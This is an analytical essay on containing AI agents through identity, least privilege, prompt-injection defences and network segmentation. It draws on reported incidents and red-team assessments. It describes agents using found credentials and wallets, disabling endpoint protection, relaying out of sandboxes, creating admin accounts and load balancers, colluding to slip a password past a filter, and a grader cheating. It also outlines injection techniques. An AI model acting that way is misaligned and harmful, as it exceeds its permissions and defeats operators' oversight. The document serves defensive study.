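Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has argued that this kind of scoring may have contributed to the Hugging Face incident. If a grader rewards an answer without noticing that the model cheated, training makes cheating more likely. The same process could teach a model to treat a refusal as an obstacle to get around. This is a plausible explanation for the Medicare agent's behavior too, but nobody has established it.

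In June, in another of OpenAI's cases, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it. The model had found the wallet's credential in public and reasoned that the funds were "effectively abandoned". Like the agents at MegaCorp, it acted as though finding access meant it could use it.

OpenAI took a long time to notice these cases. It had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. It told the Australian agency after another 29 days, by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Ax Sharma of Manifold Security told Coker that if OpenAI can't see its own agent attacking someone in real time, other companies should assume they can't either, unless they monitor their agents while they run.

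OpenAI has since stopped models from using the live internet during training and evaluation, and it now monitors all of that activity. A company that deploys an agent to do research on the web can't block its access to the live internet without making it useless.

Such a company can at least give each agent its own identity. When an agent works through an employee's login, the records mix its actions with the employee's, and the company can't cut it off without locking the employee out. A separate machine identity makes the agent's actions easier to find and its access easier to revoke. By itself, it doesn't reduce what the agent can do, and each new identity adds a credential that someone has to protect and replace. It also helps only on systems that recognise the identity, and the Medicare portal didn't require one.

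### The confused deputy

Many agents have more rights than some of the people who use them. This creates the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own rights to act for someone who has fewer rights.

The programmer Norm Hardy described the original example in 1988. A compiler, which turns source code into programs, had permission to write to the folder that held a computer centre's billing records. Users could choose where the compiler saved some of its output. One user named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it. The user did not have permission to write to that file, but the system checked only the compiler's permissions.

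A company assistant that serves everyone through one account can also expose data to employees who aren't allowed to see it. Suppose the account can read the wiki, the sales records and the payroll, and a salesperson who is allowed to read only the first two asks the assistant for a colleague's salary. The payroll system returns the salary because the assistant's account has the right permissions, so the salesperson gets it without exploiting a software flaw or stealing a password.

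The usual remedy is for the agent to pass on the requesting user's rights. Each system then allows an action only if both the user and the agent have permission for it. If $U$ is the set of things the user may do and $A$ is the same set for the agent, the request is limited to $U \cap A$. The salesperson can still ask about the wiki and the sales records, but not the payroll. If the agent gives part of the work to a second agent, the limit becomes $U \cap A_1 \cap A_2$, so a chain of agents can never do more than the person who started it is allowed to do.

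This guarantee comes from logic rather than experiment, and it holds only if every system carries out the check and no agent can fake the user's identity. Irregular's analyst agent already had no more than an ordinary user's rights on the wiki, but it got past the check by forging an administrator's session. Passing on the user's rights would not have prevented that.

Limiting an agent to its user's rights also makes it less useful. An overnight job has no user, so it needs an identity with rights of its own. The salesperson could no longer get the company's average salary from the assistant, even if management were happy to share it, because the assistant couldn't read the salary records needed to calculate it.

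#### A deputy that found more rights

In Irregular's backup experiment, the agent began as a confused deputy and then gained new rights. The scenario assumes an attacker has got into MegaCorp's internal chat, where staff can ask the agent to store files. The attacker asked the agent to download a file that was actually malware, and the server's endpoint protection blocked the download.

The agent tried to switch off the protection but lacked the rights. It then looked through its own folder of tools and found an administrator's password in a maintenance script unrelated to downloads. It used the password to switch off the protection and saved the malware, although the attacker had asked only for the file. Irregular documented one run in which this worked.

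The agent was able to escalate its access because the password never expired and gave full control of the server, although the script needed it only to read one system file. A short-lived credential would probably have expired before the agent came across it, and one limited to reading that file could not have been used to switch off the protection.

Against agents, limiting what a credential can do matters more than limiting how long it lasts. In the cloud intrusion that Sysdig described in May 2026, an agent probably went from a cloud credential to a copied database in under six minutes, so a credential that expired after an hour would have given it plenty of time. In the Hugging Face incident, one of the agents stalled when its credentials didn't cover what it tried next, which is some evidence that narrow rights work.

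The main drawback is that somebody has to work out which rights each job needs before it runs. This is difficult with agents because companies value them for handling tasks that nobody specified in advance. If the rights are too narrow or expire too soon, the agent fails at legitimate work. Under instructions like MegaCorp's, it may then look for a way around the failure.

### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

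The attacker in the backup experiment could talk to the agent, but an outsider using prompt injection may not need to. Prompt injection is an attack in which text that an agent reads acts as an instruction. In *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) trace it to a basic property of language models, which receive their owner's instructions together with the material they are working on and can't reliably tell the two apart.

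In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instruction. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instruction in a web page, an email or a shared document for the victim's agent to read. A single web page containing such an instruction can affect every user whose agent opens it.

Passing on the user's rights gives little protection against the indirect form, because the user is the victim. For example, a finance director might ask an assistant to summarise an email that contains a hidden instruction to forward the company's accounts. Both the director and the assistant are allowed to read the accounts, so the request passes the check on $U \cap A$.

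Brodt and colleagues cite the programmer Simon Willison's three conditions for stealing data this way: the agent must read untrusted material, have access to sensitive data, and be able to communicate with the outside. Removing any one condition prevents the theft but makes the agent considerably less useful. For example, an assistant that answers customers' emails by looking up their orders needs all three.

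Companies can also have an agent draw up its whole plan from the user's request before it reads anything untrusted. Hidden text then can't add new steps, though it can still alter the details of the planned ones. The fixed plan makes the agent less adaptable. Attackers have also gotten around it by writing instructions that take effect only after the user's next ordinary message has started a new plan.

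### How far injected instructions spread

Brodt and colleagues call these attacks promptware because they have come to resemble malware, and divide them into seven stages. Their "privilege escalation" stage is jailbreaking, or getting a model to do something its training or instructions forbid. It doesn't necessarily involve gaining rights on a system. Their "lateral movement" stage is closer to the usual meaning and covers any spread from the first agent to other agents, users, applications or systems.

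A review of 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 found lateral movement in none of the 3 cases from 2023, 3 of the 12 from 2024, and 8 of the 21 since then. These 11 cases fall roughly into four groups based on how the attack spread.

| How the attack spread | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's broad permissions gave it control of other programs or services | 4 | A calendar invitation made Google Assistant operate devices in the home |
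| The instructions copied themselves to other users or code repositories | 3 | An email made email assistants repeat its instructions in outgoing messages |
| The instructions passed through connected applications or a software pipeline | 3 | Text on a code-hosting site made an AI browser take data from Gmail |
| One agent passed the instructions to others in the same system | 1 | A web page or document infected a group of cooperating agents |

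The share of cases with lateral movement rose from 25% in 2024 to 38% in the latest period, but this is weak evidence of a trend. If the true share had stayed at 25%, there would still be about a one in eight chance of finding lateral movement in at least 8 of 21 cases. Brodt and colleagues also chose prominent cases, many of them researchers' demonstrations, instead of a random sample, and an attack that spreads is more likely to become prominent. Some of their totals for other stages are inconsistent with one another, though the count for lateral movement matches their list of cases.

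The review shows that an attacker can use connections between applications to reach an agent with wider rights. In one demonstration from August 2025, instructions in a ticket on the project-tracking service Jira reached the coding assistant Cursor, which then leaked credentials. In most companies, permission to write a ticket gives little access, while a developer's coding assistant can often read keys and run programs.

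One agent can also gain the use of another's rights by persuading it. In Irregular's social media experiment, one agent wrote posts and could run code, while only a second, reviewing agent could submit posts for publication. A malicious user asked for a post that included an administrator's password and claimed that management had approved it. The reviewing agent usually refused, but in some runs the writing agent persuaded it by repeating the claim about management. When a filter for sensitive data then blocked the post, the two agents worked together to disguise the password until it passed the filter.

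### Narrower tools and human approval

Brodt and colleagues rated the proposed defences by how much each would interfere with an agent's work and how much effort it would take. The ratings are their judgements and don't come from tests.

| Control | Loss of usefulness | Effort to install | Effort to maintain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the agent only the tools that its current step needs | Medium | High | Medium |
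| Placing an intermediary between the agent and sensitive data | Low | Medium | High |
| Detecting instructions that copy themselves | Low | Low | High |
| Running the agent's actions in an isolated environment | High | High | Low |
| Asking a person to approve sensitive actions | Medium | Medium | Low |

Giving an agent only the tools it needs for each step applies least privilege within a single task. An assistant summarising a document, for instance, could not send email until it reached a step that required email. This limits how far an attack can spread, but injected text can still make the agent misuse the tools available at the current step.

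Approval looks useful because it can stop an action regardless of what led the agent to propose it. In the ten-hour breach that Unit 42 investigated, branch protection kept backdoors out of the company's cloud files. Branch protection often relies on such approval, so this is some evidence that approval works.

People can also approve malicious changes. Brodt and colleagues describe a demonstration by the security company Trail of Bits in which a prompt injection made GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, insert backdoors that passed human review. An attack on the code editor Cursor bypassed the approval step.

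Reviewers' mistakes matter more when an agent keeps trying. If a reviewer wrongly approves 5% of harmful requests, and an agent submits 20 different versions of one, the chance that at least one gets through is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. A reviewer who remembers the earlier versions should do better, but one who handles hundreds of requests a day may do worse. A company can reduce reviewers' workload by asking for approval only when an action is hard to undo or crosses a boundary, such as changing permissions, though this may leave some important actions unreviewed.

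Using a second model to review an agent's work would save people's time, but the evidence is discouraging. Irregular's reviewing agent sometimes gave in to the other agent, and OpenAI's automated grader marked some answers correct even though they relied on unauthorised access. Forlini also reports that on 6 October 2026 another of OpenAI's automated graders tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

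### The AI tool in the Binance theft

In October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, in part by using the company's own AI tools for lateral movement. By Binance's account, they also used a fake job interview and a tampered developer tool (Constantin, 2026, *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*). *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the intrusion lasted months and that Binance's internal AI tools helped the attackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on the wallets that hold its cryptocurrency.

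In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, a security expert argues that the theft exposed failures in workplace AI security as well as the risk from fake job interviews. But the account of what happened comes from Binance, which has an interest in presenting the attack as hard to prevent.

*Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that the exchange has rebuilt systems and withdrawn credentials linked to the affected engineers. Withdrawing credentials shuts out an intruder who holds copies of them, but it doesn't settle what an internal AI tool should be able to reach. An intruder with a real employee's login can ask such a tool for help without having to trick it with hidden text. Filters against prompt injection would not stop that request, but a tool with no access to the wallet engineers' machines could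 not carry it out.

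## Does network segmentation contain a capable agent?

Network segmentation limits which machines an internal AI tool can contact, so the tool can't help an intruder reach the others. But companies need to allow many connections, and agents have repeatedly found ways to misuse them.

### Zones, microsegments and egress control

A firewall between two zones checks each attempted connection against a list of rules. A rule typically specifies a source, a destination and a kind of service, such as web pages or remote login. The strictest firewalls block any connection that no rule allows. Many companies put their public servers in a perimeter zone, between the internet and the internal network, so that an intruder who takes over a web server still has to get through another firewall.

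A firewall between network zones has no effect on traffic inside a zone. In an office zone of 500 laptops, each laptop may be able to connect to the other 499. Microsegmentation checks traffic at each machine, using firewall software on the machine, the hypervisor that runs a virtual machine, or the cloud provider's network rules. A rule can then be as narrow as "the payroll application may contact the payroll database".

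On a flat network of 1,000 machines, there are 999,000 possible connections, counting each direction separately. If each machine needs to contact only five others, microsegmentation can cut that to 5,000, or about 0.5%, but the company first has to identify which connections it needs. In CISA's 2025 guide, *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust, Part One*, companies choose which systems to protect and map their dependencies before writing and deploying any rules. If a company misses a dependency, the new rules break its own software, and the quickest fix is often a rule that allows too much access.

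Attackers usually need an outbound connection from a compromised machine to send it instructions and take data out. Most of their AI agents need one too, because the model normally runs elsewhere and works through that machine. Egress control can either block known bad destinations or allow only approved ones. Attackers can easily get around a blocklist by using a new address.

| Control | What it can block | What it leaves open |
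|---|---|---|
| Firewalls between zones | Most movement from one zone to another | Movement within a zone, and through permitted connections |
| Microsegmentation | Most movement between neighbouring machines | Connections that each machine's work requires |
| Egress control | Contact with unapproved outside systems | Misuse of approved outside systems |

### Why fewer connections can stop an intrusion

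Suppose each machine is allowed to connect to $d$ others, chosen at random, and an intruder who controls one machine takes over each of those with probability $p$. Each captured machine then leads to $dp$ more on average. If $dp$ is below 1, the intrusion stops after an average of $1/(1-dp)$ machines, including the first. If $dp$ is above 1, the intrusion can spread through most of the network.

| Connections per machine | Chance of taking over each | New machines per captured machine | Result in a network of 1,000 |
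|---|---|---|---|
| 999 (flat) | 1% | 10 | Nearly every machine |
| 20 | 1% | 0.2 | 1.25 machines on average |
| 20 | 10% | 2 | About 80% of machines, if it gets going |
| 5 | 10% | 0.5 | 2 machines on average |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 | About 89% of machines, if it gets going |

Segmentation lowers $d$, while patching and separate accounts lower $p$. A more capable agent raises $p$ because it finds flaws and credentials that a weaker one misses. A network with 20 connections per machine might therefore contain last year's agent but not this year's, even with the same rules. Tighter segmentation can compensate up to a point. In the last row, where a reused password gives the intruder a 50% chance of compromising each machine, even five connections per machine are too many to contain it.

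The probabilities are invented, and connections in real networks, unlike those in the model, aren't random. A few systems, such as a monitoring server that can run commands everywhere, connect to almost every machine, so an intruder who takes over one of them can spread widely whatever the average is.

### How intruders get around the boundaries

Some boundaries fail because a permitted destination can forward traffic elsewhere. In May 2026, some of OpenAI's research agents could access the internet through a service that applied central controls. According to OpenAI, they used it to reach Hugging Face, where users can host small applications, and set up a relay there with login tokens that people had left exposed. Five minutes later, an agent ran a Google search through the relay, which gave the agents access to whatever an application on Hugging Face could reach.

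Shared services inside a company create the same problem. Firewalls can block all direct traffic between two zones and still leave a path through a server that both use. The package service that OpenAI's agents used to get out in July is the best-documented case, but identity servers, backup systems and build services also have to accept connections from many zones.

A credential that works in several zones also weakens the boundary between them if some connection is open. At Hugging Face, the agents had already taken over a cluster that stored the key for joining the private network, so they could join it.

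An intruder with enough rights can change the rules that segment a network. On 19 July, agents that had stolen credentials for OpenAI's cloud created public load balancers, which direct traffic from the internet to internal systems. OpenAI says this potentially exposed a limited part of its research infrastructure. The agents did not have to break through a firewall, because the stolen credentials let them create a new route into the network. Windows networks have a similar weakness. A domain administrator can usually change the firewall settings of every machine in the domain, so microsegmentation that relies on those settings may fail once an intruder gains administrator rights over the domain. A company can manage its network rules with separate accounts on a separate system, but it then has to protect that system especially well.

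Network boundaries also weaken without an attacker. OpenAI warns that gaps often result from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks. Even Zero Energy, AISI's hardened range, had a router mistake. Most companies change their networks more often than AISI changed that one.

### What CISA's human testers got through

CISA has published several of its red-team assessments, in which its staff imitate real attackers against an organisation that has agreed to the test. These assessments didn't involve AI agents, but they took place on working networks with real employees, unlike almost all agent tests.

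CISA (2023) describes a 2022 assessment of a large critical infrastructure organisation with several sites that were physically far apart. The testers moved laterally across the sites and reached machines next to the organisation's sensitive business systems. CISA also found that most of the organisation's servers could send traffic to the internet without restriction, so controlling outbound traffic would have been an obvious improvement.

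OODA Loop's *CISA Releases Red Team Assessment on Critical Infrastructure* reports that multifactor authentication prompts, an identity control, kept the testers out of one of the sensitive systems, and that they did not complete a workable plan for entering a second. The obstacle to the second was probably lack of time, which would limit an agent less because it can work through the night and try several plans at once.

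In an assessment that began in 2023, testers took full control of a group of Solaris servers at a federal civilian agency but could not move from there into its Windows network because they had no credentials for it (CISA, 2024). They got into the Windows network separately, by phishing, and found unsecured administrator credentials that gave them control of the whole domain.

Nadeau (2024), writing for IBM, stresses the agency's poor firewalling and lack of segmentation, which let the testers move in and out of both the Solaris and Windows parts of the network. Both accounts can be right. The network did little to stop the testers, so only a missing credential delayed them, until they found another way in. About five months into the assessment, CISA had to tell the agency's security team about the intrusion.

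The third organisation did have a perimeter zone. Security Boulevard's *Response to CISA Advisory AA24-326A* (2024) summarises how the testers took over a public web server, moved through that zone, and compromised the domain and sensitive business systems. A perimeter zone does little to contain an attacker if its servers can still reach the internal network. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* criticises the organisation for relying too heavily on detection software on its machines and having too few network protections.

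### Two organisations, one kind of attack

In August 2026, CISA published two assessments it had run at the same time, one on a government services body and one on a water and wastewater operator. The testers used the same playbook on both, according to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026). They took over the whole Windows domain in both organisations and reached the systems each had named as most sensitive.

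At the government body, the testers began with a web application that still had default passwords. They used it to send phishing emails from an internal address and gained control of four workstations. The certificate system then let an ordinary user obtain a certificate in someone else's name, which gave the testers privileged accounts. Afterwards they found passwords in plain text and cloud keys that never expired. Better segmentation might have stopped the workstations from reaching some servers, but the decisive weakness was in the domain's identity services, which workstations in a Windows domain normally need to contact.

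Staff at the government body never acted on the alerts, and the testers read the security team's email to check whether anyone had noticed. At the water operator, staff caught the first malicious program and took affected machines off the network in 10, 2 and 20 minutes. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) credits the operator with stopping the first attempts from going further.

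Taking a machine off the network is segmentation applied during an attack. The staff cut all connections only where they had seen a problem, so the rest of the business could carry on. This worked well enough that the testers had to change their approach. Security Magazine's *Red Team Discoveries Support Organizations in Assessing Risk* (2026) reports that they switched to assumed breach, and that the operator caught and contained some of their later activity too, but not enough to prevent the domain from being compromised.

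An agent would have given the same staff less time to respond. In the PaperCut campaign, agents that went from a foothold to control of a domain took between 5 and 144 minutes. A response within two minutes would have come before any of those takeovers was complete, but a response after 20 minutes would have been too late for some of them.

Across the five organisations, a login prompt, a missing credential and staff who disconnected machines visibly stopped or delayed the testers. None of the accounts describes a firewall alone stopping them. This is some evidence against relying on segmentation, but it is limited because several of these networks had little segmentation to test. The accounts may also leave out connections that a firewall blocked, since these are less memorable than the takeover of a domain. CISA did not attack any of the networks again with better boundaries, so the assessments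 can't show how much difference those would have made.

### Tests with and without segmentation

In 2022, Illumio, which makes microsegmentation software, commissioned the security-testing company Bishop Fox to imitate ransomware attacks on networks with and without its product. Illumio reported that the product stopped attacks from spreading in about ten minutes, nearly four times faster than detection software alone. This evidence is vendor-funded, and the testers imitated known ransomware. An agent that looks for a new path whenever one closes could do better than those simulated attacks.

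The closest result for agents comes from Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, whose AI defenders made every server on a 30-machine network refuse connections by default. The attacking agent then captured nothing, but nobody could have used the servers either. At the other extreme, GPT-5.5 twice crossed from one network segment to the next in tests by Liu and colleagues. These results show the range of possible outcomes, but not where an ordinary segmented company would fall within it.

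### How OpenAI rebuilt its test environment

OpenAI now concludes that denying its sandboxes direct internet access was not enough, because the agents could exploit other systems that had it. OpenAI calls this indirect route "transitive" access, and its new design bars high-risk work from either direct or transitive access.

OpenAI began its response on 20 July by denying all outbound connections from the sandboxes, blocking and then removing the package service, and preventing anyone from creating more internet-facing load balancers. It also disabled 311 package repositories that agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts they had created.

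OpenAI's permanent design has separate layers of network isolation at the sandbox and in the wider cluster, so an agent that breaks out of its sandbox should still face the cluster's layer. If each layer had a 5% chance of failing and the failures were independent, both would fail only 0.25% of the time. But if one stolen administrator credential could switch off both, the chance of both failing might be close to 5%. OpenAI therefore says it is adding controls to stop a compromised machine or service from changing its own network boundary.

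OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can still reach, which addresses the weakness that mattered most in July. As an exception, high-risk work may still use a service that supplies cached internet content when a task needs it, and other research may use the service to fetch live pages with case-by-case approval. Cached pages are much safer than a live connection, but the service is still shared, and agents used an earlier version of such a service to build their relay in May.

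The other changes concern detection and shutdown. OpenAI is adding sensors, tripwires that no legitimate program should touch, and automatic tests of its alarms. Its monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity is discovered, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. Under a new rule that wasn't followed in June, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that such an alert is false.

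Even if everyone meets both targets, an hour could pass before the pause, far longer than the intruder in Sysdig's May case needed to copy a database. The network boundaries have to contain the agent until then to prevent damage. OpenAI is also working on tools that would end an evaluation automatically when nobody responds.

### What AISI changed

AISI's incident in the same month had a different cause. Its agents reached real people through internet access that AISI had deliberately given them, not by getting past a network boundary. AISI says no agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's other systems, so the fact that the sandbox held is little evidence of its strength.

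AISI's guidance divides isolation into three parts: which tools a model may use, whether it can escape to the machine it runs on, and what it can reach over the network. In July, AISI isolated the agents from its machines but left the network open. A company could make the same mistake by putting an agent in a well-built container and giving the container unrestricted access to the web.

The unsanctioned activity went undetected for up to three days. It began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring flagged it on 28 July, when data left a test system through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

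AISI promised to tighten control of internet access, monitor evaluations as they run, and review how it designs its tests. Staff must now justify giving an agent internet access instead of treating it as the default. The monitoring is meant to flag or block actions outside the task. AISI is also checking that tasks have a legitimate solution, because some agents in July wrongly believed that theirs did not. By 1 October, AISI had completed the first phase of this work with support from the NCSC.

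Others have recommended going further. Experts interviewed in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) suggested that tests of the most capable models may need air-gapped environments, which have no outside network connection. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (November 2026) advises testers to use short-lived credentials, rehearse emergency shutdowns, and not rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

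The last piece of advice is sound even though such safeguards can help a great deal. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production instructions and harness cut agents' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. A hundredfold reduction would still leave about seven, and it took only one agent to find the credentials that started the attack.

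### Do the new boundaries work?

The best public evidence comes from OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026. It describes how the company built an offline environment and then had its strongest models attack the environment's boundaries. The models escaped hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet, and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

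These are the same three kinds of failure that OpenAI had seen in July, and they occurred in an environment designed to prevent them. The result is still partly encouraging, because OpenAI found the holes before an agent used them in an uncontrolled run and could close them before relying on the new defences. The exercise is also a more demanding test than a review by engineers, because it used the kind of attacker that the boundaries have to contain.

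But finding some holes doesn't prove that none remain. The next model may find paths that the current ones missed, as GPT-6 Astra did on Zero Energy after GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. OpenAI therefore plans to repeat its tests regularly. It is also judging its own work with its own models, so a test by an outside organisation would be more convincing.

Most companies could copy only part of this design. A laboratory can take a test environment offline with some inconvenience, but a retailer's web servers have to accept connections from strangers, and its staff need email. Industrial sites can disconnect more easily. *CISA unveils a six-step blueprint for isolating critical infrastructure during cyberattacks* (Plumb, 2026) describes guidance from CISA and allied agencies on building isolation points into the systems that run physical equipment, so that an operator could cut those systems off during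 an attack and keep essential services going.

### Is identity now the main boundary?

Many security specialists now treat identity as the main boundary, an idea that goes back well before AI agents. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (Special Publication 800-207; Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) argues that a system should not trust a request simply because it comes from inside the company's network. In its design, a policy engine decides whether to grant each request based on who or what is asking and the state of the device, and a separate enforcement point allows or blocks the connection.

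Evidence from intrusions strongly supports this position. In the cloud, an intruder with a valid credential often needs no network route. The testers in CISA's 2026 assessments took over both domains through identity weaknesses, and eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) accordingly emphasises identity and cloud controls. The Hugging Face intrusion also relied mainly on stolen credentials, and in the ten-system example, separate accounts limited the intruder.

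Zero trust, as the NIST publication describes it, is not a reason to ignore network boundaries, although people sometimes cite it as one. The publication lists microsegmentation as one of several ways to build a zero trust system. It also warns that an attacker with stolen credentials may still gain access, and that someone who subverts the policy engine could approve requests that it should refuse. It adds that attackers might induce a software agent with administrative rights to do something the attackers lack permission to do, which is another example of the confused deputy problem.

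The argument for segmentation is that it can still protect systems when identity controls fail. If a server has flaws that let an attacker bypass the login, a firewall can still keep the attacker from reaching it. As agents get better at finding such flaws, more intrusions could depend on them. More capable agents therefore strengthen the argument for segmentation on a company's own network, even though they also make each boundary easier to break.

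Segmentation matters even more where patching is slow. Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that advises owners of industrial control systems, points out in *AI Attacks on OT* that many of these systems can't install a fix within three days, but that their owners can decide how much to expose to the internet. A machine that must run software with known flaws for months has few other protections.

Segmentation can also reveal an intruder. A laptop that tries to contact 200 servers may break no rule on a flat network, but on a strictly segmented one, a firewall blocks most of the attempts and records each refusal for staff to investigate. Agents that make many attempts should leave many such records. The benefit disappears if nobody reads them, as happened at the government body that CISA tested, or if the agent learns from the first few refusals to use only permitted connections.

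The argument that segmentation gives defenders time is weaker. At Hugging Face, the private network delayed the agents by less than two hours. A delay that short helps only if defenders read their alerts and disconnect machines before it ends. Delaying human attackers was often useful even without a quick response, because they got tired, ran short of money or moved on to an easier target. Delay alone is less likely to stop an agent, because its operator can keep it running by paying for a few more tokens.

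So identity controls should come first in most companies, particularly in the cloud and around domain administrator accounts. But a company that already has separate accounts and narrow permissions would be wrong to flatten its network, because its security would then depend on every exposed service having no flaw that an agent can find. The evidence so far doesn't show how much each control adds to the other.

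### The missing experiment

None of the well-known agent evaluations changes one network boundary and keeps everything else the same. GOAD, The Last Ones and Zero Energy each use a single network design, and they differ in too many ways for us to isolate the effect of segmentation by comparing their scores.

A suitable experiment would use several identical copies of a realistic company network, including a cloud account and shared services. The same agent would attack every copy from the same foothold, with the same harness, token budget and target. The researchers would switch individual boundaries on or off.

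| Boundary | Off | On |
|---|---|---|
| Zones | Every machine may contact every other | Firewalls allow only listed connections between zones |
| Microsegmentation | Machines in a zone may contact one another | Each machine accepts only the connections it needs |
| Egress control | Any outside destination | Approved destinations only |
| Administrator accounts | One set, valid everywhere | A separate set for each zone |
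| Control of network rules | Ordinary administrators can change them | Only a separate management system can |

Testing each boundary alone would miss how they work together. For example, a firewall may add little protection when one password opens everything, but much more when each zone has its own accounts. Five boundaries that can each be on or off give $2^5$, or 32, combinations. Running each combination twice would take 64 runs, with 32 runs with each boundary on to compare against 32 with it off.

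Running the agent 32 times with a boundary and 32 times without it is enough to detect large effects. If the boundary cut the agent's overall success rate from 90% to 60%, the test would find a statistically significant difference about 80% of the time, by the usual standard. Detecting smaller effects, or interactions between particular boundaries, would take more runs. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 per run on Zero Energy, model fees for the 64 runs would be about $10,750, but building the network would be the main expense.

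Success rate alone would be too crude a measure of segmentation. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs, and if an agent always succeeds, its success rate can't show that a boundary tripled its work. Researchers should also record how long the agent took, how many machines it controlled, and how many of its actions a monitoring system could have caught. They would also need to simulate employees and customers to check whether the segmentation blocks legitimate users.

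The researchers should then repeat the experiment with defenders who can disconnect machines. Some boundaries may be almost useless against an agent with unlimited time but decisive when staff respond within ten minutes. A stronger model could also reverse the ranking of the boundaries, so the researchers would need to keep the network private and repeat the whole test with each new generation of models.
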